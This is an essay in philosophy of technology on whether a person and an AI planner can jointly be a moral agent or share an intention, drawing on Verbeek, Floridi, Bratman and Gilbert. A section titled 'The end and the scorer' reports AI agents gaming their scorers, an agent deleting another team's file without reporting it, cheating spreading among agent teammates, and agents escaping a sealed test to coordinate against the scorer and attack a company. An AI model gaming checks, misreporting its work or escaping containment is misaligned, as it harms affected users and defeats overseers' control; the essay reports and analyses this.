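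*Material Agency*, an article on how to ascribe agency to objects, associates Latour with the strong view that humans and nonhumans play functionally equivalent roles in a network, and Ihde and Verbeek with a weaker one. Verbeek rejects Latour's symmetry between people and things, but he agrees that when someone is shot, we should locate agency in "the assembly of both" gunman and gun rather than in either alone.

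In a symposium on Verbeek's work, which Selinger introduces in *Confronting the Moral Dimensions of Technology Through Mediation Theory*, Ibo van de Poel reconstructs Verbeek's argument that moral agency belongs to human–technology associations. Philosophers usually require a moral agent to have intentionality and freedom. Verbeek holds that people and devices have intentionality jointly, because devices direct what people perceive and do. He redefines freedom as the ability to relate to the forces that shape us, rather than the absence of such forces, and argues that human–technology associations have this too.

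His main example is obstetric ultrasound, which changed abortion practices although nobody developed it for that purpose. Parents who learn that a fetus may have a congenital disease now have to decide what to do, and refusing the scan has become a decision too.

This is convincing about influence, but the step to a shared moral agent relies on both meanings of intentionality. The scan affects what the parents are directed at, and the parents form an intention. Verbeek connects the two by pointing out that our intentions depend on how we interpret the world. That is true, but it leaves the same gap as Hanson's argument about the car and the rope. A doctor who explained the diagnosis in words might change the parents' view of their choice even more than the scan did, and we would not conclude that the doctor and the parents had become one subject. The ultrasound also gives the parents new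 agent-relative reasons, because the child is theirs. A technology can evidently change a person's reasons without becoming part of the subject who has them.

In *Can Technological Artefacts Be Moral Agents?*, Peterson and Spahn (2010) reject all three premises they find in Verbeek's argument: that artefacts actively shape how people exist in the world, that people and technologies no longer exist separately, and that technologies have intentionality. A man-made path through an Alpine valley steers walkers, but it does not intend anything. The Pope influences many people's opinions, but he and those people still exist separately.

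Redaelli (2022), in *Composite Intentionality and Responsibility for an Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that critics have misread Verbeek, who never attributed intentions to devices and meant only that devices give direction to what people do and think. This reading of Verbeek seems right, but it weakens his argument. We could easily see how technologies might share in moral agency if they had intentions, but a path also gives direction to what people do, so giving direction is not enough to show that technologies share in moral agency.

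Peterson and Spahn are less convincing when they say that technologies are passive and only designers and inventors are active. They had bridges, word processors and bombs in mind. It would be odd to call Ana's planner passive on a night when it sends messages that neither she nor its designers have read. But this activity is a reason to ask whether the planner itself is an agent, which is a separate question from whether Ana and the planner together form a single agent.

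### One agent, two or three?

In the symposium, Peterson challenges Verbeek on how many agents there are when a gunman fires a gun. Verbeek locates agency in the assembly of gunman and gun, but insists that he is not denying human responsibility. Peterson thinks Verbeek can hold both views only by counting two agents for a single shot, the gunman and the gunman-with-gun. This raises the question of why the gun should not count as a third.

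Verbeek answers that he never posited two agents. A person can acknowledge that a technology has shaped an action and still take responsibility for it. This avoids the double counting. But since the person acknowledges the influence and takes responsibility, the person seems to have been the only agent all along.

Christian Illies and Anthonie Meijers offer a dilemma in the same collection as Verbeek's chapter. An association of a man and a pistol might be either a new unity or a hybrid. If it is a new unity, it needs all the properties of a moral agent, including intentionality, freedom, and the ability to understand moral options, reason about them and act for moral reasons. Verbeek does not show that the association has these properties. If it is a hybrid, the relevant properties belong to one of its parts, the man, and it is a mistake to credit them to the whole. Illies and Meijers add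 that we imprison only the man for murder.

Verbeek can fairly reply to the last point that saying a pistol helped to shape an action does not commit him to blaming the pistol. The dilemma is still harder to escape with a pistol than with an AI system, because Illies and Meijers can assume that all the reasoning happens in the man. In the dispatch case, Ana and the planner may each supply half of an argument, and neither half may be enough to settle on a destination, so the reasoning would not be wholly in either of them. That would still not make the pair a moral agent, since somebody also has to grasp the moral reasons as moral reasons, but it is a better ground for calling them a unity than anything in the theory of perception. This ground depends on how the two reach a decision, which we cannot learn from mediation alone.

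The critics can also explain technology's influence without positing a new agent. Illies and Meijers propose that artefacts alter a person's "action scheme", the range of actions open to her and how attractive each one is. A driver who is late for work can still speed over a speed bump, but she may wreck her car. *How artefacts influence our actions* describes this influence in terms of how facts about artefacts change our reasons for action. This account fits the dispatch case well. If the planner forecasts that the brother's raft will reach the rocks by three o'clock, Ana's reason to hurry becomes more urgent, but she still has that reason as his sister.

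A technology can matter morally without being an agent or part of one. Peterson and Spahn imagine a terrorist who presses a button on a suitcase that holds a small atomic bomb in one version and is empty in the other. The bomb affects whether pressing the button is wrong, but it is not an agent. Van de Poel makes a similar point about laws, which shape what people do and which we judge morally. *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey 2014) therefore proposes "moral factors" as the better category.

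### Was agency ever purely human?

Verbeek grants that technologies have no moral agency by themselves, but his most radical reply to his critics is that humans do not either. He argues that moral decisions come out of interactions between the two, and that the purely human agent with which his critics compare technologies is an invention of modern philosophy. He suspects that wounded pride explains some of the resistance to his view, as it did with Copernicus and Darwin.

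Even if nobody acts free of technology, the agent need not be the person plus the technology. Nobody could make a promise without a language learned from other people, yet a promise binds the person who made it, not the people who taught her the language. Van de Poel warns against inferring that a part has a property because the whole has it. A person can think, for example, but a person's leg can't. Verbeek's reply invites the opposite mistake, which is to credit the whole with something because one part could not have done it alone.

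Some of Verbeek's sympathisers think he has not taken his own principle far enough. Pavanini (2024), in *Postphenomenology and Human Constitutive Technicity*, objects that the idea of hybrid intentionality presupposes a purely human core, which technology reaches only when engineers put chips in brains. That contradicts the principle that humans and technologies have always formed each other. Pavanini also sees no principled line between an antidepressant and a traditional medicinal infusion, or between a modern implant and a denture or a tattoo. He prefers the view of Bernard Stiegler and Peter Sloterdijk that technology shaped human beings as they evolved. For example, once groups depended on chipped flints, members who made them well were more likely to pass on their genes.

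Verbeek could answer that his distinction concerns present experience, not its history. A woman whose ancestors evolved with flint tools can still tell her hand from the knife in it. But if Pavanini is right, every human being is already a product of technology, including Ana on a day off, so adding the planner does not turn a purely human agent into a mixed one. The ordinary person, with her family and her promises, is already the mixed agent, and we would need a further reason to think that a second one appears when she opens the planner.

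### Acts and relationships of its own

Redaelli has made the fullest attempt to apply composite intentionality to AI. He argues that it suits AI better than older devices, because AI systems make decisions and adapt to their circumstances, and he describes the result as more than the sum of human and machine. From this he develops the idea of "composite responsibility", which takes account of everyone involved in making and using a system and of how machines affect one another. Yet he explicitly assigns the machine no moral or legal responsibility. When a program that predicts reoffending discriminates because of its training data, he holds only people responsible, because they chose the data. His composite responsibility therefore belongs to people, though technology influences its form.

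An agent-relative principle requires more than this, because to apply the rule against killing, we have to be able to say which killings are x's. An association of person and device might let us do that for a single act, such as one shot. But the gunman-with-gun is as short-lived as Hanson's subject, and lasts only until he puts the gun down. If he picks up a different gun the next day, he is clearly the same man, but it is unclear whether the same x is killing again.

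It is harder still to explain how an association could have relationships. Peterson remarks that anyone who accepted the assembly as a moral agent could direct a Kantian or utilitarian principle to it. Virtue ethics would not transfer so easily, because it concerns how to live and an assembly has no life. Partiality raises a similar difficulty. Ana has a brother because of her parents and her childhood, which long predate the planner. In one evening she might look through binoculars, speak over a radio and consult the planner. On Verbeek's account each of these would make a different association, but none of those associations grew up with her brother, the man on the raft. Perhaps an association could acquire a brother because one of its members has one, but the theory of mediation does not explain how.

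The account therefore does not show that a person and a technology can together have agent-relative reasons. It explains how technologies change what people notice, what they can choose and what they feel responsible for, all of which can change a person's reasons. Whether Ana and the planner could have reasons together depends on what they do with what they perceive, particularly on whether a decision could belong to both of them.

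## Can a network of people and machines be a moral agent?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, can treat a person and a machine as one moral agent by looking at what they do to others, without asking what either perceives, believes or intends. Verbeek pairs a person with a device, but this approach lets Floridi consider much larger candidates, such as a company, or a drone together with its pilot and command network.

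### Agents without minds

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) hold that whether something is an agent depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to consider. A skipper who deals with the rescue station by radio considers only the messages between them, while an engineer who services the planner also looks at its code. At the chosen level, an agent must be interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can also change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). A planner that answers Ana's questions, updates its forecasts overnight and revises its methods after each rescue would be all three.

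A moral agent must also be able to act for good or evil. Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on whatever the observer measures. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold for the planner is that no message may misstate a vessel's position by more than 500 metres. The false message to the skipper then makes the planner evil, even if its previous ten thousand messages were accurate. "Evil" here doesn't imply a bad motive. On their account, moral agents need no mental states, free will or responsibility, and they can include animals and organisations.

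On this view, Ana and the planner can easily count as one agent. The skipper can't tell which of them wrote a message, so at the skipper's level the station is a single agent. At Ana's level there are two agents, and neither description is wrong.

Critics reply that some levels leave out too much. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* contrasts the user's view of a system with the designer's. If a fixed table controls what the system does, the designer's view shows that it is not a moral agent, and the designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, goes further and rejects, in debates about moral agency, any level that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it. One can accept this and keep the method, because people choose a level for a purpose. The skipper's level is adequate for deciding whether to trust the station's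 next message, but not for deciding who owes an apology for a mistaken one.

### Six delays of two minutes

Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, defines "distributed morality" as good or evil that results from interactions in a network of agents, where each interaction is neutral in itself or too slight to matter. He excludes cases like a gang whose members each throw a stone at someone, because the harm is just the sum of individual wrongs.

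In his model, an action must cross one threshold to count as good and another to count as evil. Most actions cross neither. A man who speeds on a motorway may harm nobody because the other drivers take care, and a gift to charity may be too small to help anyone.

Suppose that a swimmer can survive for 60 minutes after a distress call, and that the boat needs 49 minutes to reach him. Six reasonable delays of two minutes each then hold it up. Ana rereads the planner's proposal, the planner waits for a newer forecast, and a crewman goes back for a spare radio. The automatic harbour gate has to finish its cycle, the boat gives way to a ferry that is running on autopilot, and the neighbouring station's software is slow to confirm that it has no boat nearer. The boat arrives after 49 + (6 × 2) = 61 minutes, and the swimmer is dead. With any five of the delays, it would have arrived after 59 minutes,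 in time to save him.

Most of Floridi's own examples are of good outcomes. The Co-operative Bank in Britain gave a charity £15 when a customer opened a credit card account linked to it, another £2.50 if she used the account within six months, and 25p for every £100 she spent. A customer who spent £2,000 would raise £22.50. Between 1994 and 2007, the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million.

He explains the idea by analogy with distributed knowledge, a notion from logic. One person knows that either the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it, and another knows that it isn't in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but the pair, which he calls a "supra-agent", does.

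Heersmink (2016), in *Distributed Cognition and Distributed Morality*, doubts that the analogy fits, because the two people together know something that neither knew before, whereas the £3 million is exactly the sum of the donations. He compares the knowledge case to a couple trying to remember a show from their honeymoon more than 40 years earlier. One recalls that John Hanson was in it, the other suggests *Desert Song*, and the first recognises the title.

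Heersmink is right about the bank, but the six delays are a better example for Floridi, because each delay added some minutes while the death can't be divided among them. However, the extra minutes were fatal because the water was cold, and the water is not part of the network. The couple put their memories together by talking, and the two people looking for the car would have to do the same before acting on what they jointly know. Nobody put the six delays together, and if somebody had, Ana might have skipped her second reading and the swimmer might have lived.

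### Three cyclists and four boats

Deaths like the swimmer's are difficult for moral theories that start from intentions. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, points out that if Alice means to cause one thing and Bob another, and the two together cause a third, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob meant to cause the third. If we hold people responsible only for what they meant to do, nobody is responsible for the third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports Matthias's related argument that a "responsibility gap" is growing as computers become more complex and people control them less directly.

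Floridi models his remedy on the training of neural networks, in which engineers trace errors in the output back through the nodes that produced it and adjust the connections. Similarly, Floridi would identify a harmful outcome and the network of agents that caused it, and treat every agent in that network as fully responsible, whatever it intended. The agents then correct what they do, and the process repeats until the outcome is good enough. An agent must be able to regulate its own actions, interact with others and learn. The harbour gate runs the same cycle every night, so it would not qualify. But Ana, the crewman and any of the software that learns would each be responsible for the whole death, rather than a sixth of it, unless they could show that they had no part in it.

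The legal model is strict liability, which makes people liable for some kinds of damage even if they were not at fault. Floridi illustrates his version with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Cyclists in the Netherlands may ride two abreast but not three. In 1948 the court held each of three cyclists entirely responsible for breaking this rule, because any of them could easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, a fourth boat had joined three others on a river where only three could moor side by side. The court held only the fourth boat responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to put things right.

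Floridi concedes that responsibility without fault can be unfair, and he calls some cases tragic. In others, he thinks advance warning makes up for at least part of the unfairness. If all the agents know they will answer for the result, and know that the others know it too, they are likely to restrain themselves and each other. He answers the objection that the scheme is unrealistic by saying that we already use a cruder one when we blame presidents and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about. He also admits that the scheme could make agents too cautious or drive them out of the network altogether. It might also make Ana careless. She could stop rereading the planner's proposals to avoid any part in the next late arrival, but rereading them may be how she catches a wrong position.

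### Whose reason is it?

This does not make the network a bearer of reasons. Floridi states that faultless responsibility is "theirs", meaning the agents' and not the network's. He declines to follow the legal model in which a company can be liable in its own right. So when the swimmer drowns, up to five agents are responsible on his account, and they do not together form a further agent.

The scheme's purpose is also largely agent-neutral. Virtue ethics focuses on the agent, while deontology and consequentialism focus on the action. Floridi's approach focuses on whoever or whatever the action affects, which he calls the patient. If what matters is that the patient ends up better off, every agent has the same aim, in this case the swimmer's survival. The Dutch rulings fit this well, because the court asked who could most easily put things right, and ease of acting does not make a reason agent-relative.

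It doesn't fit that Floridi leaves a passer-by who could have warned the cyclists off his list of responsible agents because the passer-by did nothing to cause the problem. That exclusion would follow from the rule "Every agent x ought to answer for what x helped to cause", which is agent-relative. But Floridi assigns responsibility mainly to prevent harm, so if holding passers-by responsible prevented more harm, he would have little reason to leave them out. In any case, the rule would apply to Ana and the planner separately.

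A constraint would be even harder to derive, because an ethics based only on how the patients ended up would include no special objection to Ana and the planner being the ones who deceive the skipper.

The threshold that Floridi and Sanders propose looks more like a constraint. It applies to an agent's own actions, so one lie counts against the planner even if it prevents ten lies by other systems. But the observer chooses what to measure, and could get a neutral standard by measuring the total number of lies on the radio channel instead. Judging something by its own record also doesn't give it a reason to act. For example, we call a smoke alarm good if it never fails to go off, but we don't think it has a reason to go off.

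Partiality is hard to reconcile with the level of abstraction at which a composite counts as one agent. In a footnote to the garage example, Floridi explains that we perceive the supra-agent at a level where we do not observe its two members. If the station is a single agent only when we don't observe Ana separately, then at that level we can't observe that the man on the raft is her brother either. We could observe the relationship at a finer level, but there we would also observe Ana separately, and he would be her brother rather than the station's.

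### The landmine and the speed bump

Johnson objects to calling machines moral agents. She adopts the traditional account of action, in which an agent's mental states cause outward behavior that affects someone it can help or harm. Computers can meet every condition except the one about mental states, which must include an "intending to act". John and Jack may have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and both may see a gun, but only John forms an intention to act and shoots. Johnson attributes the difference to John's freedom. Some computer systems also behave in ways their programs do not strictly determine, but she answers that we have no way of knowing whether this resembles human freedom.

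Johnson also denies that machines are morally neutral. Suppose a landmine kills a child years after a battle. Neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. She takes the same view of a program that plants a worm in vulnerable computers and learns to do so more efficiently. She concludes that designer, artefact and user "acted as one".

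That sounds like a composite agent larger than Ana and her planner, because it would include the planner's designers. But the phrase is better suited to explaining an event than to identifying who had a reason to prevent it. By the time the child steps on the mine, the designer and the soldiers may be dead and so no longer have a reason to spare the child, and the mine never had one. Johnson herself calls machines components of human moral agency, which leaves the people as the agents.

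Floridi generally answers objections about intention by saying that a network may have no mind, so we have to judge what it does by its effects on the recipients. He offers this as a complement to the ethics of intentions. He is blunter in *The Ethics of Information* (Floridi, 2013), where he counts intentionality among the "very foggy ideas" on which ethics relies. He also complains there that people dismiss whatever seems counterintuitive in ethics, although they accept counterintuitive facts elsewhere, such as that whales are not fish.

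The comparison with whales doesn't help him much. Biologists could point to lungs and milk, but the dispute about moral agents is partly about what we need the term for. A mindless network may qualify if we need the term to record who or what did harm, but some kind of mind seems to matter if we need it to identify who has reasons. The swimmer's death is just as bad if nobody meant it, but a reason to leave the harbour sooner can only guide something that is able to take it into account.

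Brey objects to dropping responsibility from the definition of a moral agent. We normally think a moral agent can reason about right and wrong, expect it to behave morally, and hold it responsible for what it does. He allows that some machines may meet the first two conditions, and would call these "quasi-moral agents". He calls anything that influences a moral outcome, including a person, a moral factor. A speed bump that slows traffic is an intentional factor, and a pothole that does the same is an accidental one. On his account, the six delays are accidental factors, and only people can bear responsibility for them.

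Brey also notices that we try to improve a person by appealing to them to behave better, but try to improve a network by moving its parts or changing its rules. After the swimmer's death, the station could ask Ana to read faster and could reprogram the gate, but it could not usefully appeal to all six sources of delay as a group. This contrast is less sharp for the planner. Brey had speed bumps in mind when he wrote that we can interact only physically with things that can't deliberate. Ana can give her planner an argument in words, and it may send the boat elsewhere as a result. That makes the planner more like a person than a speed bump is, though it doesn't show that the planner understands a moral argument as a moral one.

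### Who is in control?

Heersmink counts some systems as agents. He defines an agent as something that can form intentions and realise them. A blind man who is used to his cane can use it without thinking about how, so the man and the cane together realise his intentions and count as an agent. Some large laboratories are not agents in his view, because no central controller has the intentions that the researchers and their instruments carry out. Heersmink has a similar doubt about the bank's donation scheme, and that doubt applies equally to the six delays.

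Heersmink does not extend responsibility to the combination of a person and a device. In 2012, Apple's new maps sent some drivers heading for an Alaskan airport onto a taxiway, and others heading for the Australian town of Mildura into a national park. Apple removed a senior executive, and Heersmink thinks the drivers should also have been a little sceptical of the directions. But he thinks it makes no sense to blame the driver and phone as a unit, because the phone has no intentions and punishment means nothing to it.

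Wachowski (2018), in a commentary with the same title as Heersmink's paper, disagrees with Heersmink about how to decide what belongs to a system. Heersmink looks at how closely a user has integrated a device into her thinking. Wachowski prefers to treat a distributed system as a mechanism, whose parts can be far apart and work together only temporarily. On this view, Ana and a planner in another city could form one system even if she found the planner awkward to use. But Wachowski does not dispute Heersmink's main claim about agency, and a mechanism, such as a clock, need not be an agent.

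The dispatch case falls between the cane and the laboratory. Ana questions the planner too often for it to resemble a cane, yet their exchange ends in one order to one boat. A closer parallel is Heersmink's example of engineers discussing whether to release an air-control system with a minor bug. Releasing it could endanger people, and holding it back could cost many of the engineers their jobs. Heersmink thinks the whole group can share responsibility if they release it and it causes harm. Unlike the six sources of delay, the engineers considered the question together and settled it. Ana and the planner do the same, although only Ana is a person.

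## Can a person and an AI system share an intention?

Heersmink's engineers acted together, not just side by side, and philosophers call the state that makes this difference a shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates the difference with an example from John Searle. It starts to rain in a park, and everyone runs to the same shelter. They avoid colliding, but each person is only trying to stay dry. If they were dancers making the same movements as part of a performance, they would be running there together. An onlooker might see no difference between the two cases. Likewise, no one can tell from the order that reaches the boat whether Ana decided with the planner or alone after consulting it.

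### Bratman's conditions

Michael Bratman's account, the most influential, starts with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit his sister in Boston next month may not yet know how he will get from the airport to her house. The plan still leads him to look for a ticket, rules out a trip to Paris on the same dates, and stays in place unless he learns something new. In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman builds shared intention out of such plans.

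Ludwig, in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, sets out the conditions from Bratman's 2014 book. Suppose that two people do J together, where J might be painting a house or travelling to Boston:

1. Each intends that they J, by way of the other's intention as well as her own, and by way of subplans (plans for the details) that fit together.
2. Each believes that they will J if both intentions persist, and that each intention depends on the other to persist.
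3. The intentions do depend on each other in this way.
4. All of this is common knowledge between them.
5. The shared intention leads to J through mutual responsiveness, which means that each adjusts to the other's plans and actions in ways that track the end they both intend.

The first four conditions are for sharing an intention, and the fifth is for acting on it. J has to be something two people could do without acting together, as when they happen to take the same plane. Otherwise the account would be circular.

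Condition 1 excludes many cases. If one traveller means to get the other to Boston by throwing him into the boot of her car, his intention plays no part in her plan. If one painter means to paint the whole house green and the other means to paint it purple, their subplans can't both succeed. Ludwig adds a case in which four neighbours are each preparing the national anthem for an audition. Each knows that the other three practise at six o'clock with their windows open, and intends to join in so that all four sing it together. But none of them knows that the others have the same plan, so they sing at the same time without intentionally singing together.

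Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for a shared intention. A person and an AI planner who met all of them would therefore share an intention, but failing one would not rule this out, because they might still share an intention in some other way.

### Does the planner intend anything?

Asarnow's *Shared Agency without Shared Intention* summarises Bratman's view that an intention has three functions. It settles a question, so that the agent stops deliberating. It rules out incompatible options, and it gives the agent the problem of working out how to carry it out. We can look for all three in the planner. Once the pair has chosen the northern raft, the planner should stop reopening the choice at every small change in the wind. It should drop its earlier plan to refuel the boat at two o'clock and start working out a route. A capable planner could do all of this, and we could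 confirm it from the log.

But an intention would also have guided the planner in circumstances that never arose, and we can't tell from the log whether the planner would have abandoned the rescue if Ana had phrased a question oddly. Bratman allows that the complicated contents of condition 1 may be only implicit, and that a web of dispositions may be enough to support them, including a disposition to react with "oh darn it!" on failing to support a partner. This doesn't exclude a program in principle. But the reaction would be poor evidence of an intention, because a language model learns from text in which people often apologise. If the planner fails to account for the crew change at midnight, whether it allows for the change the next night is better evidence than its apology.

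The condition "by way of the other's intention" is hard to meet on both sides. Suppose that Ana usually accepts the first option on her screen, so the planner comes to list its preferred destination first. The boat then goes where the planner calculated that it should, but by way of Ana's habit rather than her intention. Ana isn't forced, as she would be if she were put in the boot of a car, but the case fails the same condition.

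Ana has to intend that they make the rescue partly by way of the planner's intention, and she can hardly do that if she thinks it has none. If she regards the planner as an elaborate chart, she does not meet condition 1, even if the planner does. So whether the two share an intention in Bratman's sense depends partly on what Ana thinks of the planner.

Bratman's condition that subplans fit together is easier to meet. If the planner proposes a search pattern that would use all the boat's fuel, and shortens it when Ana points this out, their plans fit as well as most colleagues' do. Ludwig thinks this condition is too strong. In his example, Sue and Jake agree to paint half a house each, both working clockwise from opposite sides, but Jake starts in the wrong place. Each stops on reaching the other's paint. They have intentionally painted the house together, although their plans never quite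 fitted.

### If the planner went offline

A rescue may not meet the belief condition. If the planner puts the chance of reaching the raft in time at 30%, it doesn't seem to believe that the rescue will succeed, and neither will Ana if she trusts the figure. Ludwig argues that when the stakes are high, people can still reasonably intend to do something together with little confidence that they will succeed or that their partners will persevere. If they do succeed, they have done it together intentionally. Ludwig concludes that conditions 2, 3 and 4 help keep a shared intention stable but aren't part of what it is. By that reasoning, the planner needs to meet only condition 1, which is also the hardest to verify.

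Bratman gives three reasons why two intentions might depend on each other to persist. The trip may be no fun alone, it may be impossible alone, or the travellers may have exchanged promises. Ana's case is closest to the second. If the planner went offline, she would give up working out the drift with it and use a paper chart. The planner stops when she stops, because its designers made it that way. Each intention (if the planner has one) therefore lasts only as long as the other, as the condition requires. But Ana can decide halfway through the night that she would rather work alone, whereas the planner may have no such choice.

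For common knowledge, Bratman requires only that these facts be largely out in the open, so that each participant could learn them from evidence. Ana and the planner both have the transcript of their exchange, but their intentions must be in the open, and Ana knows less about the planner's than she would about a new colleague's. She has some idea what people who volunteer for sea rescue want. Her best evidence about the planner is how such systems behave when pursuing an easier substitute would not achieve the end they have been given.

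### The end and the scorer

Researchers have measured this. When an AI agent exploits a flaw in the way its work is checked instead of doing the task, they call it reward hacking, or simply cheating. Gray Swan is a company that tests AI systems for safety. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. The results varied enormously:

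| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The sea-rescue equivalent would be a planner that marked people as recovered because the station counted recoveries.

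Condition 5 requires responsiveness that tracks the shared end, and a system that cheats in more than half its runs is often tracking something else. One that cheats in one run in 125 is a much better candidate for sharing an intention. But a low rate can't show what the system intends, because a planner that aimed to save the people in the water could get the same score as one that had only learned to avoid what testers count as cheating. The figures are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, whose measured rate was 4.1%.

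A high rate of cheating does not settle the question either, because no particular rate marks the point at which a shared intention becomes impossible. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute describes similar behaviour, but its use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intent to deceive. Human partners also sometimes act against the end they share. Ludwig describes a sibling who sometimes spoils the other's contribution to avoid being outshone, though never enough to make the project fail, and he thinks the two are still doing it together.

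Responding to a partner can even lead an agent away from the shared end. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The agents readily adjusted to their teammates, but they picked up a way of avoiding the task. The teammates were also AI agents, so the experiments do not show what a planner would do after watching Ana cut a corner.

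Faisal also recalls an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a sealed cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. If coordinated behaviour were enough for a shared intention, those agents would have shared one with each other but not with the people who set the test.

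### A partner built to obey

Bratman's core case is a small group in which no member has authority over another. Each member can intend that they all act because she can rely on the others to continue if she does, even though they control their own intentions. He treats it as a special case when one person controls what another does. Ana's case seems to be of this kind, since she can change the planner's instructions or shut it down.

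Authority alone can't prevent a person and an AI system from sharing an intention. In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney describe a ship's crew in a storm. The sailors haul on ropes at the captain's orders without knowing the whole plan, but they can still intend the ship to reach harbour, and they and the captain are bringing it there together.

We can tell a system that intends the rescue from one that merely carries out instructions when an order conflicts with the rescue. Suppose Ana, exhausted, swaps two digits in the coordinates and directs the boat to an empty bay. A system that merely carries out instructions would send it there, while one that intended the rescue would question the order. If it also intended the rescue to happen by way of Ana's intention, it would leave the decision to her once she had seen the mistake. A planner could be built to do this. Its designers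 might have made it intend whatever its users intend, but it could still share an intention with them, because Bratman allows people to join in for different reasons. One traveller may go to Boston for the museums and the other because her friend asked her to. Likewise, the planner would still be aiming to save the people in the water if its reason were that Ana wants them saved.

In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby describe two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them at gunpoint. They deny that this is collaboration, since the unwilling cook doesn't intend the end. A threat works on someone who would rather be doing something else, so the planner is like the cook only if it has a contrary aim for obedience to override. We therefore need to know whether it has any aim at all.

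Strasser and Wilby doubt that an AI system has an aim of its own. They distinguish reasoning about means to a fixed end from choosing and reconsidering ends, and hold that AI systems can be expert at the first but are "completely silent" on the second. They still think it is wrong to call such a system a mere tool. Infants do things with other people long before they have an adult's understanding of minds, so acting together can't require everything philosophers have found in adult agents. Strasser and Wilby propose a minimal kind of joint action, with different requirements for the person and the machine, in which the person supplies the end.

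Strasser and Wilby argued partly that human-level general AI was unlikely to come soon, which was a safer prediction in 2023 than it is now. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also took a step that nobody had assigned to them. But they took it as a means to a score that other people had chosen, so Strasser and Wilby's distinction still holds. The distinction is harder to apply in the dispatch case. If the planner recommends saving the two strangers because there are two of them, it has ranked one outcome above another, though perhaps only by a standard that its designers gave it.

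Under a minimal account of joint action, we could say that Ana and the planner made the rescue together. This would not show that they shared an intention, because the planner would not need to intend the goal. Asarnow similarly argues that agents who cannot form plans, such as small children, can share agency in the moment but cannot extend it over time. A planner that started afresh with every question would have the same limitation, but one that kept a plan through the night could come closer to Bratman's model.

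### Someone to defer to

Zhang and Varshney deny that an AI system can share an intention. They imagine a playwright who replaces his actor with a program that reads the lines aloud. The actor knew that the two of them were making a play, and knew that the playwright knew it too. They call this "consciousness of consciousness", following Sebastian Rödl, and think the program would lack it however well it read the lines. On their view, acting together requires an "other" who can recognise one's reasons and respond to them, and a program only simulates this.

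Their argument relies on Ben Laurence's account of collective action, which is less demanding than Rödl's. Laurence requires at least one suitably placed member to know what the group is doing without having to observe it. Other members may defer to that person, but their actions must each make sense as part of the group's activity. Ana and the planner seem to meet these conditions, because Ana knows they are trying to rescue the people on the raft and the planner's calculations make sense as part of the attempt.

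The difficulty comes when Ana defers to the planner instead. Suppose a crewman asks why the boat is going the long way round the headland. He is told to ask Ana, and she says the planner chose the route. If the planner can't have a reason, the explanation ends there and nobody knows why the boat is going that way. Zhang and Varshney describe a similar case, in which an artist can say only "that's just how the AI rendered it." But Ana can ask the planner about the headland, and it may answer that the tide is running too strongly on the short side. Once she has checked this against a tide table, she knows the reason herself, whether or not the planner does.

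Zhang and Varshney would say that the planner has only simulated giving a reason. That may be true, but it depends on their assumptions that AI systems are not conscious and that sharing an intention requires consciousness. They list whether AI systems are conscious among the questions that need further work. The other assumption is a substantial claim about sharing, and Bratman's conditions do not include it. Someone who already accepts Rödl's view has good grounds for excluding the planner, but the example of the playwright gives little reason to accept that view.

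### What Marta can demand of José

Margaret Gilbert rejects Bratman's account for a different reason: it leaves out what people who act together owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) imagines Marta and José walking to the bank together. If José stops halfway, Marta has a standing that a bystander does not obviously have to demand that he go on and to rebuke him for stopping. If José wants to go home, he needs Marta's agreement and can't simply announce that he is leaving.

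Gilbert explains this by joint commitment. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse it "as a body", meaning that they are to act and speak so that together they imitate a single endorser of the goal. In the basic case, they become committed by openly expressing their readiness to be committed, and neither can then cancel the commitment alone. Each can make demands of the other because each is a co-author of the commitment.

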